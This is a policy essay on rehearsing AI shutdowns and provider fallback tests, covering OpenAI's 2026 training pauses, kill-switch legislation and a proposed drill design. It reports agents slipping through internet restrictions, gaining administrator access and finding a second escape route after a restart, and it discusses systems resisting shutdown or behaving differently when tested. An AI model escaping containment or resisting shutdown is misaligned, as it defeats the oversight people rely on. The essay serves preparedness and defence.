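OpenAI has paused training twice since July. The second pause was in October, when it stopped training its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, The Wall Street Journal reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, presents such pauses as part of its normal method. Two real pauses are better evidence than a successful drill that a company would act, but they are little evidence of how fast it can act when agents are causing damage.

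In the long term, OpenAI aims for a shutdown procedure that needs no human decision in severe cases. This would remove the hesitation of June 27 and most of the wait on July 19. But false alarms would be more disruptive, since each one would interrupt a training run with nobody to overrule it.

The shutdown system would also have to be out of the agents' reach. On July 19 the agents had administrator access to a whole research cluster, and a shutdown program running on that cluster could have failed along with everything else there. Engineers had a similar problem in 2024, when they could not get through an overloaded control plane. An emergency route built for outages might help in both cases.

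### Promises to rehearse

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, its first policy on severe risks from its models, said that an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, would call for safety drills at a "recommended minimum yearly basis". The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to check that the company's response would hold up against commercial pressure and its own culture. This promise was fairly weak even then, because the panel could only recommend a drill and OpenAI's leadership would decide whether to hold one.

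The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, dropped even this. Its list of changes includes "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI said it was moving to a more durable approach in which it would continuously attack its own safeguards and assess how well they work.

There is a reasonable case for the change, since a company that constantly alters its software needs more than a yearly drill. OpenAI has partly followed through. In November 2026 it said that teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from its training systems and to contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. This is much harsher than any scheduled test and directly relevant to how the agents got out in July.

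But attacks on safeguards test whether the safeguards hold, while a drill tests what people do after they fail. The 2023 policy treated these as separate needs, and the events of 2026 suggest that was right. Several of OpenAI's failures between May and July were the kind a drill is meant to find: a team noticed something odd but did not pass on what it meant, on-call staff were unsure when to stop a run, and a list of models was incomplete.

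Yearly drills might not have prevented the incident, since the Manchester exercises showed that an organisation can rehearse a failure several times and still not fix it. OpenAI might also have held drills between 2023 and 2026 without announcing them. But a tabletop exercise in which the facilitator described an alert like the one on June 27 and asked who could stop the run would have taken only an afternoon.

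In its August technical report, OpenAI says it will clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. It is also writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate. These changes are sensible, but the plan does not say that OpenAI will rehearse them. Rehearsal could help because someone with the authority to stop an expensive training run may still hesitate the first time. OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, and it could use the revision to bring the drills back.

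No test result is available for the shutdown itself. OpenAI's May governance policy and its two August posts do not report a rehearsed shutdown, its duration or what it missed. The best figures come from the real event in July, when responders were working under pressure and using a procedure that OpenAI has since changed.

### What the law asks for now

Two sets of rules for AI developers are relevant to emergency plans. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, according to CIO Dive. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes developers responsible for reducing the risk of harm from their systems and asks for technical documentation that officials can review.

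In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets both. According to the policy, OpenAI has an incident response plan that covers how staff detect, rank, investigate and contain a safety incident and decide whether to report it to the authorities. OpenAI commits to reviewing the policy at least once every 12 months but does not commit to rehearsing the plan.

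The same policy lists losing control of a model as a severe risk, defined partly as being unable to shut the model down. OpenAI sorts its models into three tiers for this risk, based on how independently they can work and how well they can deceive people or evade monitoring. Whether a model can be shut down also depends on the company, but the policy has no measure of how quickly or completely OpenAI's staff could do it.

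The policy is OpenAI's interpretation of its duties, and regulators might interpret them more strictly. If OpenAI is right, a developer can satisfy both sets of rules with a plan that nobody has practised. By contrast, Regulation SCI requires American stock exchanges to test their plans every year, and DORA requires some European banks to undergo simulated attacks. An AI provider whose models these banks use may have no equivalent duty to show that it can keep serving them or shut its models down.

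## How could a coordinated test of AI providers be designed?

Lawmakers, regulators and researchers have proposed several kinds of test for AI emergencies. Most would examine what a model can do, or ask banks how they would cope if something failed. Few would require anyone to switch to a backup or stop a model and measure how long it takes.

### What people have proposed

*Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), a January report by the British Parliament's Treasury Committee, called for AI stress tests in finance. The tests would help firms prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). A typical shock would be many trading programs selling at once, which is a different problem from a model that stops responding.

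The Bank of England's first reply had the same focus. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that the Bank would simulate "herding", in which AI agents make the same trades and deepen a sell-off. But PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reports that the Bank was also adding AI scenarios to its operational tests.

Those operational tests come closest to rehearsing a fallback. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2026 round on the disruption of a cloud company and other outside suppliers. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the 2027 round will include a scenario on frontier AI (the most capable models) and will look at how firms restore their services. A separate exercise in December 2026 will cover how the authorities coordinate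 during several simultaneous AI-related incidents.

In the 2024 round, however, firms modelled the effects of a disruption and discussed them in workshops. If the 2027 round has the same format, no firm will operate a backup. Discussion can still produce useful findings. The 2022 round concluded that a bank should plan not only to find another way to send payments but also to limit the harm from late ones, for instance by giving customers credit.

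Shutdowns come up mainly in academic work. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes that AI companies, their computing suppliers and government agencies hold regular tabletop simulations so that staff remember the emergency procedures, which include withdrawing a model and cutting off the hardware it runs on. Participants would only talk through a shutdown, not carry one out.

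*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how governments and companies should respond when an AI system escapes human control. The executive summary recommends installing automatic "circuit breakers" now but does not mention rehearsing them.

The American proposals mostly concern a provider's models and paperwork. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory tests of whether models pose risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such tests don't cover the people who would have to stop the model.

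The FRONTIER Act, which six members of Congress introduced in July, would require developers to write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Neither summary mentions a drill. WLRN also covers the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards institute would write guidelines on tracking and controlling AI agents.

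The *AI Kill Switch Act*, also from July, comes closest to the subject. A summary from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, describes a response that escalates from a slowdown to a full shutdown. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers providers that earn at least $500 million a year from a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. They would have to "maintain a technical capability" to stop the model and cut off its users. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring that providers be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

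The bill does not require anyone to test any of this in advance. If the government orders a shutdown, officials must verify afterwards that it happened, through audits, telemetry or on-site inspections. The first full test of a kill switch could therefore be a real emergency. A small amendment requiring a yearly drill would fix this, because officials could use the same audits and inspections to check the drill.

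### Why separate tests would all pass

A bank or hospital can already test its fallback by sending its requests to a different provider for an hour. Simple arithmetic shows why thousands of successful tests like this could be misleading.

Suppose three providers serve the whole market. Provider A carries 40% of all use, and B and C carry 30% each. B and C run at 80% of capacity, so each could carry 37.5% of all use and has 7.5 percentage points to spare. Together they can absorb 15 points, or 37.5% of A's use.

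Suppose A has forty customers, each with 1% of total use. Each picks its own quiet day, moves to B or C for an hour, and passes the test because the new provider has room for another 1% of total use. An industry body could truthfully publish a 100% success rate. If A then fails, all forty customers move at once. B and C have room for only fifteen of them, so the other twenty-five, which make up a quarter of all AI use, are left without a provider.

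B and C would face demand one third above their combined capacity. If their software did not refuse the extra requests quickly, service would slow down for their own customers too. Programs often resend failed requests, which adds to the load.

How much B and C can absorb depends heavily on how busy they normally are.

| How busy B and C normally are | Spare capacity (points of total use) | Share of A's users they can absorb |
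|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.7 | 17% |
| 80% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 70% | 25.7 | 64% |
| 60% | 40 | 100% |

To cover the loss of A completely, B and C would have to leave 40% of their chips idle on an ordinary day. No company is likely to pay for that to benefit a rival's customers.

Smaller models would reduce the shortfall. If a smaller model needs half as many chips per request, A's customers would need 20 points of capacity instead of 40. B and C would still be 5 points short, but they could free that capacity by also moving their own customers who use 10 points to smaller models. Everyone would then get some service, but B and C would have to give some of their paying customers worse service to help A's customers, who don't pay them.

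Another possibility is to serve the most important users first. If A's hospitals, banks and power companies account for less than 15 points, B and C could serve all of them, as long as they knew which requests came from those customers.

The real calculation would be more complicated. Providers might rent more chips, and some customers could wait until the evening. But if A and B rent from the same cloud company, one fault there could disable both.

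A regulator could do this arithmetic without a live test by asking each provider, in confidence, for its capacity and its load at the busiest hour, and asking large customers which provider they would switch to. This survey should come first because it is cheap and might answer the main question. If it showed a shortfall as large as the one above, the next step would be to decide who gets served, and then to test whether that decision works.

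### An illustrative fallback test

The design below is an illustration, with figures chosen to make the reasoning concrete.

The test includes the three providers, the cloud companies that resell their models, and customers whose failure would hurt other people, such as large banks and payment firms. Finance is an obvious place to start because a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found outside suppliers' AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

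The regulator should choose the participants. The Bank of England's stress test is voluntary, so a firm that doubts its backup can decline. Regulation SCI makes testing compulsory but lets each exchange pick a short list of members to take part. Britain could possibly require participation through its Critical Third Parties regime, which covers suppliers that many financial firms depend on. In April 2026 the Treasury expected to decide on its first designations by the end of the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in Financial Services* (2026). In Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*, the Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, warned that an outage at a major provider could be "extremely damaging" and said she could not understand the delay.

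Hospitals should take part through a tabletop exercise on the same day, without switching anything off. The US health sector set a precedent in July 2026 with its first national tabletop exercise. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Operation Vital Signs National Cybersecurity Exercise Summary Recap* (2026) describes two days of online discussion about how the sector would respond to a widespread disruption and share resources.

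Organisers cut the participants off from everything that A provides, including its older models, its login pages and the versions that cloud companies resell. Blocking only the newest model would make the test too easy, because an outage can take down all of a provider's services at once, as OpenAI's did in December 2024. A keeps running normally for its other customers. Any participant in serious trouble can return to A within a minute, and the organisers record this as a failure.

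**Under what load.** Participants send their real requests during the busiest hours of a working day. Suppose they account for a tenth of A's normal load, or 4 points of total use. B and C could easily absorb this, and everyone would pass for the same misleading reason as before. To prevent this, B and C set aside only a tenth of their spare capacity, 1.5 points, for the test and refuse any test requests beyond that. The participants then face the same shortage that all of A's customers would face in a real failure.

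This would show what their software does when both alternatives are full, which might be to try a smaller model, queue the request or freeze. It would also show whether B and C can identify the essential requests. But a scaled-down test can't reveal faults that appear only at full size, such as the one in the monitoring tool that passed its tests on OpenAI's small cluster, so organisers could run a larger version every few years.

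The test could last six hours, which is longer than the 2024 outage. It should include the return to A, because the lack of a rehearsed restart probably helped keep the Tokyo Stock Exchange shut for a whole day in 2020. No live test could last as long as the 19-day suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, so participants could spend the following day discussing what they would do in the third week of an outage, when the staff covering for the model would be tired and postponed work would have piled up.

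Observers from the regulator would sit with the providers and with a sample of customers, and could read the logs. Their most important job would be to record every repair made during the test. The Bank of England already plans to bring institutions it does not regulate into its tests as observers and advisers.

Before the test, each customer lists its essential tasks and the quality and speed they require, and the regulator approves the list. The customer passes if those tasks meet that standard throughout the test without repairs. If they work only after a repair, the result goes in a separate category. The standard includes quality because a model may respond but still do the job badly. A customer could check quality by giving its usual and backup models the same sample of past work and comparing the answers.

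Providers B and C pass if service for their own customers stays within an agreed limit and they refuse excess requests promptly. The market passes only if the providers together can handle all the essential tasks at the same time, which no single provider's result can show.

Within a month of the test, the regulator names the firms that took part and those that declined, and publishes the shares of essential tasks that worked at the first attempt, after a repair and not at all. It does not reveal which firm had which fault. The Bank of England expects to publish the findings of its 2026 test in summer 2027, by which time the firms may be using different models.

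**Who checks repairs.** Every fault gets a named owner and a deadline. The regulator closes the case only after seeing the repaired part work in a short retest, held without notice within six months. For some faults, it will be unclear which of two companies is responsible, for example when a bank's software misreads B's message refusing a request. The organisers should assign an owner to these faults on the day of the test, so that they don't go unrepaired as the one in Manchester did.

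### Timing a shutdown

A provider can rehearse stopping its own internal work without involving any customers. The drill begins with a harmless training run and a harmless group of agents, with copies in several parts of the company. The organisers set off an alarm in the monitoring system without telling staff the time in advance. Observers measure three intervals, and OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026 provides a rough figure for each.

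| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm to decision | The system pages a member of staff | Someone with authority orders a stop | At most 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Decision to full stop | The order | An independent check finds no copies running and no working passwords or accounts | About ten days |
| Stop to safe restart | The full stop | Staff have removed the cause, someone else has confirmed it, and work resumes | Two weeks for some training; the largest run was still on hold in August |

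Measuring the intervals separately, rather than as one overall time, shows what to repair. A long first interval suggests that staff are unsure of their authority, and a long second one suggests that the list of what is running is incomplete.

Some alarms in the drills should have an innocent cause. If every drill contains a real emergency, staff will learn that they should always stop, and the first interval will shrink without their judgement improving.

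Speed is desirable in the first two intervals but can be dangerous in the third. After OpenAI restarted its evaluations on July 7, the agents found another way out. Gruetzemacher explains that staff who relax containment before removing the threat end up back where they started. The drill should therefore include a hidden second copy or a second open route, and a restart that misses it should count as a failure, however quick.

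Observers should run the drill again with the usual control tools disabled. OpenAI's engineers lost theirs in the December 2024 outage, and in July 2026 the agents had administrator access to a research cluster. A company's normal controls may well have failed, or be under someone else's control, in the emergencies when it most needs to stop something.

For this second run, organisers block the normal administration screens, the company login and the staff chat system on a set of machines reserved for the test, so staff have to use an emergency route. If that fails too, they phone the data centre or cloud company and ask it to cut off the machines, a role that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also gives to suppliers of computing power. The call is worth timing separately, because staff at the cloud company on a Sunday night may not know who is allowed to make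 such a request.

Drills will reveal more about some emergencies than others. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly, like the halts on stock exchanges. A circuit breaker should do the same thing every time, so scheduled tests suit it well. For a system that resists, Gruetzemacher recommends measures that people escalate step by step, since the system may adapt or leave dormant copies on other devices. Stopping harmless agents in a drill is weak evidence that these measures would stop such a system. Some models also say during tests that they think they are being tested, so good behaviour in a drill may not carry over to an emergency.

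Four full drills a year for three years, all successful, would be consistent with a chance of failure as high as 22%, by the formula for clean records. Small training jobs could be stopped automatically every week, and 156 clean results would lower that limit to about 2%, but only for small jobs. The times and faults recorded in the full drills are therefore more useful than the number of passes.

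### Objections

The most serious worry is that a test could hurt people who depend on AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members asked whether using a kill switch on one system could also impede payments across the financial system. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, has warned that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once.

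If they are right, it is better to discover this in a test that affects a tenth of A's users and can be reversed within a minute than in a real shutdown by a government or a provider. Organisers also need a rule for calling off the test. At Chernobyl, the operators went ahead after the test had already departed from its plan. The organisers of this test would cancel if any participant was short of staff that day, or if B or C was already unusually busy.

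That reply does not work for hospitals, where even a minute's interruption might matter, so the design leaves them out of the live part of the test. As a result, the test provides the least information about the users with the most to lose. A hospital could partly make up for this by trying its fallback on copies of old records, away from patients.

Attackers could also use a published list of failures. Publishing only totals and participants' names seems safe enough, because these don't reveal who is weak or where. Few people should have the detailed list of faults. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, nonpublic information that providers submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws, which is reasonable for unfixed faults. But complete secrecy would leave customers unable to plan. The regulator could tell each customer, in confidence, about any fault that affects it, and publish a provider's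 shutdown times once the provider has improved them.

The same bill's definition of a reportable incident excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". If a drill counts as structured testing, a provider that found agents interfering with a shutdown in a drill might not have to tell anyone. This exclusion removes a reason to avoid drills, but a rule that made drills mandatory would also need to make providers report the results.

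Competition law limits how the providers can cooperate. Rivals that know one another's spare capacity could use that knowledge to coordinate prices, and an agreement about who takes A's customers could look like dividing up the market. The regulator can remove the need for providers to negotiate by collecting the figures separately and letting customers choose their own fallback. Publishing the total spare capacity could still reveal individual figures. If B has 7.5 points to spare and reads that B and C have 15 together, it can work out C's figure. With so few providers, the regulator should probably publish only whether the total was enough, and ask the competition authority to approve the arrangement in advance. Competing banks and exchanges already hold joint tests, so the difficulty is probably manageable.

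Providers may also object for commercial reasons, since a customer that spends six hours using a competitor's model might decide to stay with it. Organizers could spread that risk by drawing lots to choose which provider to switch off and rotating the choice from year to year.

The last objection is that providers will prepare for the script, as firms can in Wall Street's October test. Participants would know the month of the AI test, but only the organisers would know the day and which provider would fail. One year the organisers might remove a whole provider, and another year a single model at a few hours' notice, as the government did to Anthropic.

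B and C could still rent extra servers for the month of the test. Organisers should therefore set the test's limits by whichever is lower, the providers' capacity that month or their recorded capacity over the previous three months. Customers could also tune their instructions for the other provider's model just before the test and stop updating them afterwards, so the retest is unannounced.
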